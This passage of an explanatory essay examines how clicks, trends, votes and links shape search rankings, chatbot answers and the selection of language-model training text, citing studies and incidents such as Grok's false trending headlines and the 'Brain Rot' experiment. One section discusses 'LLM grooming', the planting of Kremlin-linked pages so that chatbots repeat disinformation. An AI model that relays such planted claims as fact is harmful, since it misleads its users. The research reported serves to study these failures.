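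Navboost ties its records to queries, so a page that gets many clicks from people searching for "penny challenge" would not automatically gain an advantage for "a challenge to do". RankEmbed is more flexible because it can find suitable pages even when the query lacks some of the expected words. The court found that it was particularly helpful for rare queries, although Google trains it on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used. It can therefore apply what it learns from clicks on common queries to rare ones. Google also uses RankEmbed's signals when it fetches pages for its Gemini models.

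Clicks have a less direct influence on the language models themselves. Google considered using click data to pretrain its base Gemini models but decided the benefits did not justify it. It does use "Search data" to train the model that writes AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results. The plaintiffs never established what that data contained or how much it mattered.

Google's staff knew that clicks were an imperfect measure. An internal presentation that Goodwin quotes states that showing results people want to click is "NOT the ultimate goal of web ranking", because it would promote click-bait and pornography and demote official pages. The presentation still calls it close to the goal. It recommends predicting what users will click on, boosting those results, and then patching problems with quality and relevance, which it says Google had done for years. Under this approach, a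 dangerous page with many clicks stays near the top unless one of the patches demotes it.

Another Google slide compares ranking to choosing between doors and proposes scoring each door by how many people have gone through it. This is the same idea as the click-based prior in the penny example. The slide calls this method one of the strongest signals for much of Google's search and advertising, and probably the best option "if we know nothing about the user".

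### What human ratings add

Google employs about 16,000 people around the world to rate search results. Their ratings produce an "information satisfaction" score, which Google uses to test changes to its rankings and to train some of its models. Nayak testified that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. Unlike a click log, the ratings can cover pages that few users have seen, and raters can judge a page after reading it.

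The internal presentation compares about a million ratings with about 100 billion clicks, and uses an example about vets to show what the ratings miss. Click data showed that pages with "dvm" (Doctor of Veterinary Medicine) in their titles ranked too low for queries beginning with "dr". The click logs contained about a million examples of this, while a rated set of 15,000 queries contained only a couple.

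Raters also make mistakes. According to Google documents, they may not understand technical queries, cannot judge popularity accurately, and sometimes undervalue recent pages. Their instructions matter more for safety than these mistakes do. Google asks raters to imagine what a typical user wants, and a typical user who asks for a challenge is probably not ten years old. A page could therefore deserve a high rating and still be a bad answer for a child. Google measures page quality separately, which may catch some harmful pages that a satisfaction score would miss.

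### Whether the correction works on real data

Researchers developed most click corrections on simulated users who behaved as the formulas assume. The Chinese search company Baidu made a better test possible by releasing records of 1.2 billion search sessions, along with expert relevance grades for pages matching about 7,000 queries. Baidu's own team found that none of four standard corrections clearly improved on raw clicks. Hager and colleagues then repeated the work with cleaner data and more methods, training most of their models on about 1.8 million sessions.

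The corrections made the models better at predicting clicks, so they had captured a real effect of position. But they did little or nothing to bring the rankings closer to the expert grades. The training method and the information used about the pages made a much larger difference. BM25, a standard formula that scores how well the words in a page match the query, did better than every ranking model the team trained on clicks using precomputed features.

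The researchers also trained larger language models from scratch on the click data. They scored each model by adding up the grades of its top ten pages, with more weight for higher positions. Random ordering scored about 6.7. The best model, which used raw clicks, scored 8.5, and two corrections lowered this to 7.8 and 7.5. A correction raised the score of one weaker type of model from 7.3 to 7.5.

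Hager and colleagues considered several explanations. Baidu's users did show strong position bias, so the problem was not a lack of bias to correct. The training data came from the top ten results, while the graded pages came from the top 1,000 and were probably less relevant on average. Only 12.7% of the graded queries appeared in the training data. Users and experts may also want different things. If so, predicting clicks better would not produce a ranking that experts prefer, even with a perfect correction for position.

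The later paper by Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke examined another possible cause, the quality of the search engine that collected the clicks. A good search engine puts relevant pages at the top, which makes it hard to tell whether a page got clicks because of its position or its relevance. They found that this causes no bias if the model describes users' behaviour perfectly, but if the model's errors are related to where pages appear, a good search engine can make those errors worse.

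Yu, Bi and colleagues found similar results with data from Sogou, another Chinese search engine, in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025). On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a model trained on raw clicks scored 0.867 and one corrected only for position scored 0.866. The best correction, which tried to separate position from relevance, reached 0.868.

They also trained models on relevance grades that a language model assigned to the pages. These grades avoid the position bias in users' clicks because they are based on the text of each result. The table shows the scores on Baidu data, grouped by how often people make each query.

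| Frequency of query | Trained on corrected clicks | Trained on a language model's grades |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.627 | 0.620 |
| Middle | 0.638 | 0.654 |
| Low | 0.571 | 0.621 |

Models trained on clicks did slightly better on common queries, and models trained on the language model's grades did better on the rest. Yu and colleagues suggest that clicks help with common queries because many pages match such queries, so the ranking depends more on qualities such as authority, which clicks partly capture. The click-trained models were worse at telling relevant pages from irrelevant ones, probably because search logs contain few irrelevant pages. Training on both clicks and grades improved results for queries of every frequency.

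A request like "tell me a challenge to do" may well belong to the high-frequency group, where engineers have the most reason, based on these results, to keep using clicks. But the experts in the Baidu and Sogou studies graded relevance, so the scores cannot show whether clicks also promoted harmful pages.

Other recent work tries to learn from the results people ignore. People who have found what they need stop looking, so good results further down get no clicks. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) corrects for this in addition to the usual correction for position. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) instead uses how far down the page people read. In Ma's model, users keep reading until the best result they have found is good enough, or until the page seems so poor that they give up. On Baidu's data, training on reading depth produced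 rankings closer to the expert grades than comparable training on clicks.

The model also shows why a search with a single click is hard to interpret. The user may have found an excellent result, been disappointed and left, or never intended to look past the first result. A later action, such as a purchase, can help distinguish these cases, but someone looking for a rainy-day challenge usually leaves no such record.

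Ma also uses the same model to show that as a search engine improves, users have more reason to stop at the first result, so the engine collects less information about the rest. If the penny stunt were first and a safe game sixth, few people would reach the game, and the click log would contain little evidence that users might have preferred it.

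## Trends: how fast-spreading content gains rank

Click records build up over months, so a subject that nobody searched for until this morning barely registers in them. Trend detection works on a shorter timescale, measuring how quickly attention to a subject is growing rather than its total.

### How software detects a trend

The usual method compares a topic's current count with its normal count. *Intelligent Disaster Response via Social Media Analysis* (2017) describes a score that Naaman and colleagues calculated for every word on Twitter each hour:

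z = (current count − mean) / standard deviation

The mean is the word's average count at the same hour in other weeks, and the standard deviation measures how much that count normally varies. The 30 words with the highest scores became the hour's trends. *Whoo.ly* (2014), a system for finding neighbourhood news in tweets, also matches the day, so it compares a Monday at 9 a.m. only with other Mondays at 9 a.m. The examples below are invented.

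| Topic | Usual count | Standard deviation | Current count | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stunt | 50 | 10 | 200 | 15 |
| Famous football club | 5,000 | 400 | 5,200 | 0.5 |
| Rare surname | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 10 |

The football club has 26 times as many mentions as the stunt, but the stunt's score is 30 times as high. The surname also scores high with only six mentions. Whoo.ly avoids such false alarms by excluding anything with fewer than 20 mentions in a two-hour period.

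Twitter explained its own Trends list in similar terms, saying that a popular topic could miss the list if conversation about it was not growing fast enough compared with an average day. In 2011, the protest hashtag #OccupyWallStreet trended in Vancouver, Portland and San Francisco but not in New York, where the protest was. Nieman Lab's *Why hasn't #OccupyWallStreet trended in New York?* (2011) reported an analysis suggesting that the movement's growing popularity had hurt its chances. Steady growth raises the average that each new day's count has to beat. Advice about electrical safety, which gets roughly the same attention all year, would almost never trend.

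Some systems combine growth with ordinary popularity. *Cross Event Detection and Topic Evolution Mining in cross events* (2026) gives each phrase a burst score between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by the logarithms of the phrase's user and retweet counts and by a smaller factor for followers. A phrase whose count is 1.5 standard deviations above expected already has a burst score above 0.99, so the order of phrases clearly past that point depends on how many people posted and shared them.

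### How search engines favour new pages

Search engines use similar signals to decide when people want recent pages. Google calls its methods "query deserves freshness" systems. A search for "earthquake" normally returns advice on preparing for one, but may return news if an earthquake has just happened. According to Search Engine Journal, Google judged whether a topic was "hot" by checking whether news sites and blogs were writing about it and by examining its own stream of queries.

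Google Patents' *Freshness-based ranking* gives one way of turning this judgment into a ranking. The search engine first gives a page an ordinary score, S. It then calculates Q, which reflects how strongly the query calls for new pages, and D, which depends on the page's age:

S′ = S × boost(Q, D)

Q can rise when people have recently made the query unusually often, or when its words appear unusually often on news sites, blogs or social networks. The boost multiplies a page's score and can be greater or less than one, so old pages can lose rank while new ones gain it. Suppose a two-year-old safety guide scores 0.8 and a new page showing a stunt scores 0.5. If the guide gets a boost of 0.9 and the stunt page gets 1.8 during a surge in searches, their scores become 0.72 and 0.90, and the stunt page ranks first.

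A patent does not prove that Google used this formula, and this one has expired. There is better evidence that user behaviour affects freshness in some way. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes a passage from the Google antitrust case stating that the company uses data from its users to "improve the 'freshness' of results".

Link and click counts put new pages at a disadvantage, which freshness systems partly offset. The patent mentions pages "overshadowed by popular but older resources". But these systems boost new pages before many people have had time to check them. The boost can help or harm depending on what people publish first, since it could raise a fire department's new warning as much as a new video of the stunt.

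### What spreads, and what ranking adds

False stories can spread quickly even without much help from a ranking algorithm. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, carrying stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. People were 70% more likely to retweet the false stories, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Removing automated accounts did not change the result. Twitter showed tweets in chronological order for most of those years, so people's own choices probably explain much of the difference. But the study covered only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, which may not resemble news in general.

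Most large platforms now rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely people are to interact with them. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of behaviour, including replying to a tweet, even angrily, and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this ranking with a chronological one in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about them, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

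The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Users very slightly preferred its choices overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). These comparisons hold constant whom each person follows, so following angry accounts cannot explain the difference.

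Milli and colleagues also reranked the roughly 20 tweets by what each user had asked to see. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore reduce anger and partisanship while narrowing what they see. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the study examined emotion and politics, not physical danger. Engagement ranking also does not favour all extreme content. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier trial of about two million Twitter users in which the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians over left-leaning ones, but did not favour extreme political groups.

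A place on a trending list also brings attention, though perhaps less than campaigners hope. The effect is hard to measure because the event that makes a topic trend also makes people talk about it. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by studying hashtags that people had artificially pushed onto Twitter's trending list. In Turkey, attackers used tens of thousands of hijacked accounts to tweet a hashtag together and delete the tweets seconds later. In India, party volunteers copied prewritten tweets at an agreed time. Excluding the artificial tweets, the researchers estimated that trending increased new tweets by 60% to 130% within five minutes. That was only about one extra tweet per minute, but some came from people whose own contacts had not used the hashtag.

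Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the top 100 posts on Reddit's r/popular feed every two minutes for 11 months and analysed a sample of 10,000. A post with twice as many comments as another had 92% higher odds of still being in the top 50 at the next check, and one with twice as many recent votes had 161% higher odds. A post with twice the proportion of toxic or removed comments had 17% higher odds of staying in the top ten. These are correlations, so they do not show that Reddit rewards toxic comments.

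Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of position directly in *The Ranking Effect*. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the feed, each with ten posts, and rotated the posts so that different people saw the same post at different ranks. They also hid the vote and comment counts from some participants. Each participant chose one to three posts they wanted to read more about, then rated some of the posts for relevance, trustworthiness and quality.

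Moving a post from the top to the lower half of the screenshot reduced its odds of being selected by about 40%, yet only 27 participants named position as a reason for their choices. Position did not measurably change the ratings. Similarly, in the reanalysis of the song experiment, popularity affected which songs people tried more than what they thought of them. Unlike the download counts in that experiment, Reddit's vote and comment counts had no clear effect on what people chose.

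The design may explain that difference. Nearly all the posts already had many votes, and their subjects were varied enough that people could choose by interest. The ratings also appeared in a pop-up window that hid the rest of the feed, which may have weakened any effect of rank on opinion. In Wu and Zhao (2025), *Beyond Likes*, people chose between comments, and visible popularity scores did make them more likely to follow the crowd. A trending list probably has the most influence when the options look similar, as they might to a child choosing among several unfamiliar challenges.

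### Dangerous viral challenges

Some viral challenges have caused more news coverage than injuries, but others have killed people, including the "choking game", which later spread on TikTok as the "blackout challenge". In 2008, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used news reports to count 82 probable deaths from it among young people between 1995 and 2007, and may have missed others. TikTok did not exist then, so social media feeds did not create the danger, although they can introduce it to more children.

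The American Association of Poison Control Centers reported 53 cases in 2017 of teenagers deliberately exposing themselves to laundry detergent packets, and another 39 in the first 15 days of 2018, when the "Tide Pod challenge" was in the news. At the 2017 rate, 15 days would have produced about two cases. Publicity may have led more people to report cases as well as more teenagers to try the stunt, but an increase this large is hard to explain by reporting alone.

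The "Momo challenge" was mainly a scare. In February 2019, British schools and police forces warned parents that a frightening character was appearing in online videos and telling children to hurt themselves. The Guardian reported that the Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, knew of no verified evidence linking Momo to suicide. The children's charity NSPCC had received more calls about it from newspapers than from worried parents.

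Warnings can also draw attention to a real but rare danger. "NyQuil chicken", meat cooked in cold medicine, had circulated online as a joke for years when the US Food and Drug Administration warned against it in September 2022. Heating the medicine can concentrate it, and breathing the vapour can be harmful. TikTok told BuzzFeed News that its users had searched for the phrase five times the day before the warning, and about 7,000 times in a single day a week later.

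A trend detector with a mean of five and a standard deviation as high as 100 would give the second figure a score of 70. The score would be the same whether people wanted a recipe or had just heard about the warning on the news. TikTok's figures show that a surge in searches can follow a warning instead of preceding it. They do not show that anyone cooked the chicken, and they cannot separate the effect of the agency's statement from that of the coverage it received.

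### Data voids

Warnings may still be worth publishing, because they can provide reliable pages where few exist. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines a data void as a search term for which relevant information is limited, nonexistent or deeply problematic. An unusual name for a new challenge is likely to begin as a data void. The people who invented the name also made the first pages and videos containing it, so a search engine that matches the words has little else to return.

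Most data voids do no harm because few people search for them. They become dangerous when searches surge before reliable sources have published anything. Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, received few searches until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People on Twitter and Reddit quickly posted false claims linking the gunman to Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, and some of these claims reached the first page of search results. Newsweek then ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media. As with the penny warning, software cut off the correction, so search pages showed only "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders".

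Position matters especially here because users went to a second page of results for fewer than 3% of Bing queries. Data & Society's *Data Voids*, a later version of the report, notes that legitimate news eventually fills this kind of void. Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting bad pages is not enough, since new ones can replace them if nobody publishes anything better.

A search engine could instead tell people that it has found little reliable information. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls that search engines at the time of the original work were "designed to try to return something, anything". Google has since added warning banners for results that are unreliable, irrelevant or changing quickly. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) checked how often the banners appeared by running 1.4 million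 queries in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. The queries came from social media posts that encouraged people to search for something.

Google showed a banner for about 1% of the queries, and nearly all the banners were about irrelevant results. The warning about unreliable results appeared for only 301 queries in the first round and none in the last, although the quality of the results had hardly changed. Robertson and colleagues trained a model to recognise similar searches and found 29 to 58 times as many low-quality data voids as Google had marked. The banner for quickly changing topics appeared for no more than ten queries in any round. This is weaker evidence that Google's banners miss cases, because many of the topics would no longer have been breaking news when the researchers searched for them.

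Chatbots that search the web can run into the same voids. In April 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots with 13 prompts based on Russian disinformation. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. Almost all the Pravda citations were in answers to prompts about obscure details that reputable outlets had not covered.

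The study concludes that missing information explains these citations better than "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web with text meant for AI systems. Lawfare gives more weight to deliberate planting and cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, whose tests of ten chatbots found a much higher rate of repeated false claims. The two explanations are compatible, since planted pages are most likely to reach an answer when there are few others to retrieve. Estimates of how often this happens differ largely because of the prompts used. Obscure prompts produce high rates, but few people may ask them.

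### When a trend becomes an AI headline

Trending lists traditionally showed a word or hashtag, and people had to find out for themselves what it meant. In 2024, the social network X, formerly Twitter, began using its chatbot Grok to write headlines and summaries for trending topics. On 4 April, the list carried the headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", although no such strike had happened. Mashable found that accounts with paid verification had been spreading the claim before Grok turned it into a headline.

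Later that month, basketball fans joked that Klay Thompson had been "shooting bricks", slang for missing shots badly. Ars Technica reported that Grok produced a story accusing him of throwing bricks through house windows in Sacramento. In both cases, a burst of posts was enough to make the subject trend, and the language model then wrote about it as news. X warned that Grok could make mistakes, but the process had no reliable way to stop a false rumour or a joke from becoming a headline.

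Similar errors continued after Grok moved to more capable models. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts and found that it struggled to verify images and gave contradictory answers about the same video. After a mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney that December, Grok named the wrong man as the bystander who had disarmed one of the attackers. TechCrunch reported that the name, Edward Crabtree, came from an article on a barely functioning website that may have been AI-generated. Grok later corrected the name and attributed the error to viral posts. This was a breaking-news data void much like the one in Sutherland Springs, but the chatbot stated the false claim as an answer instead of listing it among search results.

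These cases show that viral posts can mislead an assistant with access to a live feed, but not how often this happens, because reporters write about the failures. In the broader tests, Grok did not clearly do worse than its competitors. In the test based on Russian disinformation, Grok-2 supported false claims in 3.8% of its answers from Switzerland, compared with 13.5% for Gemini. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false news claims 35% of the time on average, compared with 33% for Grok.

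Neither test compared the same chatbot with and without its live feed, and most of the claims had been circulating long enough for fact-checkers to answer them. A live feed is likely to be most harmful in the first hours of a story, before any corrections exist. NewsGuard's earlier results suggest why this matters more now. In August 2024, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts, often because their training data was too old. A year later, when web search was widely available, they answered every prompt.

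## Choosing training text by votes, links and resemblance

Much of the web is spam, menus and copied legal notices, so language model developers discard most of what they download. People can't read billions of pages, so developers have relied on votes, links and quality classifiers to decide which to keep.

### Reddit votes in GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the training text for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, describe training it on WebText, which contains millions of web pages. OpenAI gathered these pages from links in Reddit posts with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. The team treated this score as a sign that people had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", according to a passage quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography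 Item*.

The threshold was low, and a page with three karma passed just as one with 30,000 did. The rule removed pages that nobody had noticed, but did not by itself favour the most viral ones. It did favour whatever Reddit's users liked to post, and in 2016, 71% of those users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined OpenWebText, a public imitation of the collection, and found that 1% of its websites supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian came first, with 1.5% each.

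OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a larger version of WebText called WebText2, along with books, Wikipedia and pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes copies of much of the web. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives each source's share of the training and its size in tokens (words or pieces of words). The other columns follow from those figures.

| Source | Tokens collected | Share of text collected | Share of training | Weighting |
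|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.7 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 5.8 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 3.3 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.7 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% | 5.0 |

WebText2 made up 3.8% of the dataset (19 of 499 billion tokens) but 22% of the tokens used in training, a weighting of 5.8 relative to its size. A passage from WebText2 came up about eight times as often as one from Common Crawl. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so 66 billion came from WebText2, enough to go through it about 3.5 times. The paper's table gives 2.9 passes, which does not fit its other figures but would still mean a weighting of 4.8.

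WebText also helped decide which Common Crawl pages GPT-3 would see. OpenAI trained a quality classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered web pages, then gave every Common Crawl page a score, s, between 0 and 1. The software kept a page if a random number was greater than 1 − s. OpenAI drew the number from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values, with its exponent set to 9. This makes the chance of keeping a page

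P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−9)

A page that scored 1 always stayed in. The chance of staying in was 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for a score of 0.5, and about 1 in 500 for a score of 0. This filtering and the removal of duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. A page that had never appeared on Reddit could now benefit from Reddit's votes if its language resembled that of pages that had.

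Other developers adopted the method. *The Pile* (2021), a public training collection, included an updated set of pages chosen by net upvotes. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) gave that set 19.3% of the training mix, the equivalent of 3.6 passes through its pages.

### Which writing the GPT-3 filter favours

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description, with equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books as the good examples. They used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas, scored higher. Each effect was small. A doubling of local home values, for instance, was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in score, and all the factors together explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

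The subject of an article made a bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher, and those about sport scored about 25 points higher, than those about food. Political news and sport are also common in OpenWebText, so subjects that did well on Reddit may have had an advantage when text was chosen from the rest of the web. The study cannot confirm this, because only a third of the good examples came from Reddit links.

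The test most relevant to false cures found no significant difference between the filter's scores for 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. A false story written in the style of a news report could therefore pass the filter about as easily as a true one. Gururangan and colleagues examined what the filter would keep, but they did not train a language model on the filtered text, so they did not measure how the filtering would change a model's answers.

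### From upvoted links to upvoted explanations

Newer filters use votes less directly. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compares ways of choosing training text from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl by training the same model on each selection. The best filter tested was a classifier trained on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with answers, and half from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

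The team chose explanations by karma. Each example paired a question with its highest-scoring answer, which needed a score of at least five. The question needed at least three comments and a score of at least zero. If two answers tied, the team used the longer one. The classifier then scored the web pages, and the team kept the top 10%.

The team also tried other examples of good text. The table shows how models with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored on 22 tasks. A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect.

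| Examples of good text | Score |
|---|---|
| Instructions and upvoted explanations | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, upvoted links and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Upvoted links | 34.7 |

Pages that Reddit users had linked to were the least useful examples, while explanations they had upvoted were part of the most useful set. The comparison doesn't show whether the karma rule helped, because no version used randomly chosen explanations. The question-and-answer format may have mattered more.

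The classifier uses only words and pairs of words. It can recognise text that resembles a clear, popular explanation, but it cannot check whether that text is true or safe to follow. Simple instructions for the penny challenge might well score higher than a fire department's formal notice.

The project's results also give a reason not to copy GPT-3's weighting. When the team replaced a third of a weaker web dataset with Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources, its score rose from 23.7 to 25.9. The same change to the project's own filtered dataset lowered its score from 31.1 to 29.9. Favoured sources seem to help less when the web data is already well filtered. Later open datasets, including Nemotron-CC and the one for the Olmo 2 models, built on the project's benchmark or its selection methods.

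### Links in web crawling

Links influence training data before any of these filters run, because crawlers use them to decide which pages to download. Common Crawl's blog cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report finding that 64% of 47 language models had used a filtered version of Common Crawl's data. That data made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix. The blog post puts its share of the training tokens at over 80%, which matches its share of the text collected.

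Common Crawl sets its priorities with a measure called harmonic centrality:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v, u)

The sum runs over every other site u, and d(v, u) is the smallest number of links needed to get from u to v. A site one link away adds 1, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to v adds nothing. If each page in the earlier four-page example were a separate site, the penny stunt would score 3, the news report 2, the safety guide 1.83 and the fire department 0, which is the same order as under PageRank. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes harmonic centrality as harder to manipulate with artificial links, but like PageRank, it ignores why one site links to another.

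Common Crawl (2017) announced a list of hosts ranked this way, drawn from a graph of 385 million, to help it decide where to crawl next. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) shows that it still publishes such rankings. According to its blog, sites with higher scores are crawled more often and so appear in more of the monthly archives, which search-marketing specialists have noticed. However, Common Crawl warns on its statistics page that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in the archives, because the crawler obeys sites' restrictions and avoids overloading their servers. Links probably do more to get a site into the archive than to increase the share of its pages archived.

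Link priority does not seem to produce better training data. In *Craw4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) simulated three crawlers on a stored copy of 900 million English web pages, each starting from a random sample. One prioritized the pages with the most incoming links, one chose pages at random, and one prioritized the pages that the DataComp-LM classifier scored highest. Each crawler collected 20 million pages, on which the team trained a model with 411 million parameters. The team also ran the link-based and random crawlers until they had 40 million pages each, then used the classifier to pick the better half. The models were scored on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

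| How the crawler chose pages | 20 million pages collected | Best half of 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Most incoming links | 0.156 | 0.187 |
| At random | 0.175 | 0.196 |
| Highest classifier score | 0.213 | not tested |

Following links did worse than choosing at random both times. The number of links to a page had little relation to its classifier score. This may be because websites link to their home, login and privacy pages from everywhere else on the site, and those pages contain little worth learning, but the study did not test this.

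Yu and colleagues estimated that the link-based crawler would need 96 million pages to match the classifier-based one, which needed 21% as many, or 48% counting every page it visited. The lower figure overstates the saving because the classifier has to read a page before scoring it. The simulation also left out much of what real crawlers do, such as returning to pages that have changed.

*DataComp-LM* reached a similar result by filtering pages after the crawl. It divided the pages into fifths by the PageRank of their host and trained a model on each. The fifth with the highest PageRank produced the lowest score, 26.1. The best fifth scored 27.3, and a random sample from all five scored 27.8. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so neither study shows whether well-linked pages contain more dangerous advice than others.

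### Copies as an accidental weight

A developer who ignores votes and links can still end up weighting text by popularity, because a widely copied story appears in the collected text many times.

Developers therefore remove duplicates, partly because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. OpenAI removed documents that overlapped heavily with others, which reduced its datasets by an average of 10%. The usual software breaks each document into short sequences, then divides the number of sequences two documents share by the total number of distinct sequences across the two. Two articles with 100 sequences each, 90 of them shared, have a similarity of 90/110, or 0.82, so software that only removes copies above 0.85 would keep both.

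Ordinary duplicate removal catches copied stories but not rewritten ones. If fifty journalists each write their own article about the same stunt, the software treats them as fifty different documents. *DataComp-LM* tested a method that groups documents by meaning and thins out each group. The method discarded a quarter of the data, lowered the model's score from 27.5 to 27.1 and needed a lot of computing power, so *DataComp-LM* did not adopt it. Much of the extra weight that news coverage gives to a viral subject is therefore likely to remain in the training data.

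### The "Brain Rot" experiment

Developers sometimes update a finished model by training it on newer text, a process called continual pretraining. The text for a small update may come mostly from one source, so popular content could make up a much larger share of it than of the original training data. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how continual pretraining on viral tweets affects models.

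The team started with a million public Twitter posts. Their "junk" group contained tweets shorter than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined. The control group contained tweets longer than 100 tokens with none. Each group had about 1.22 million tokens. The team trained four models on each group and on mixtures of the two, for three passes through the text, and then briefly trained every model to follow instructions.

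The table shows the results for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which the model was prompted to think through step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text. For AdvBench, the team gave the model harmful instructions and another AI system rated how risky its replies were, so a higher score is worse.

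| Share of junk in the new text | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new tweets | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

A mixture with 20% junk gave almost the same results as one with none. As the share rose further, reasoning got gradually worse, while the risk score jumped between 20% and 50% and then stayed about level. Even the control tweets made the model worse on all three tests, so comparing the model trained on junk with the original would exaggerate the effect of junk.

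The junk tweets differed from the control tweets in both length and popularity. To separate the effects of the two, Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups chosen by length alone or by popularity alone. Each number below is the junk model's score minus the control model's.

| How the team chose the tweets | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
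| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −14.9 | −18.7 | +20.8 |

Popularity had the larger effect on reasoning, but most of the increase in risk came from short tweets, popular or not. The paper's abstract describes popularity as the better indicator of the damage, which is true only for ARC-Challenge. Choosing tweets by length alone also raised the risk score more than choosing by both length and popularity, so some of these differences may be due to chance or to the particular tweets in each group.

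Two further comparisons help show how much of the damage is specific to viral content. The team trained Llama 3 8B on randomly chosen tweets in one, and on C4, a cleaned collection of ordinary web pages, in the other.

| New training text | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Web pages from C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
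| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

About half of the total fall on ARC-Challenge and half of the rise in risk also occurred after training on the web pages, so some of the harm comes from this way of updating a model, whatever the text. Short, popular tweets did the most damage on every test, but random tweets came fairly close on RULER and AdvBench.

The Llama model was also the most sensitive of the four. Full junk training lowered its ARC-Challenge score by 14.9 points relative to the control, while the other three models, from Alibaba's Qwen series, lost between 3.9 and 6.7 points. The risk score of Qwen 2.5 7B, which is nearly as large as the Llama model, rose only from 43.2 to 44.4. In an extra test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's ARC-Challenge score dropped by about five points, this time without step-by-step prompting. That test had no control group, so part of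 the drop may again come from the update itself.

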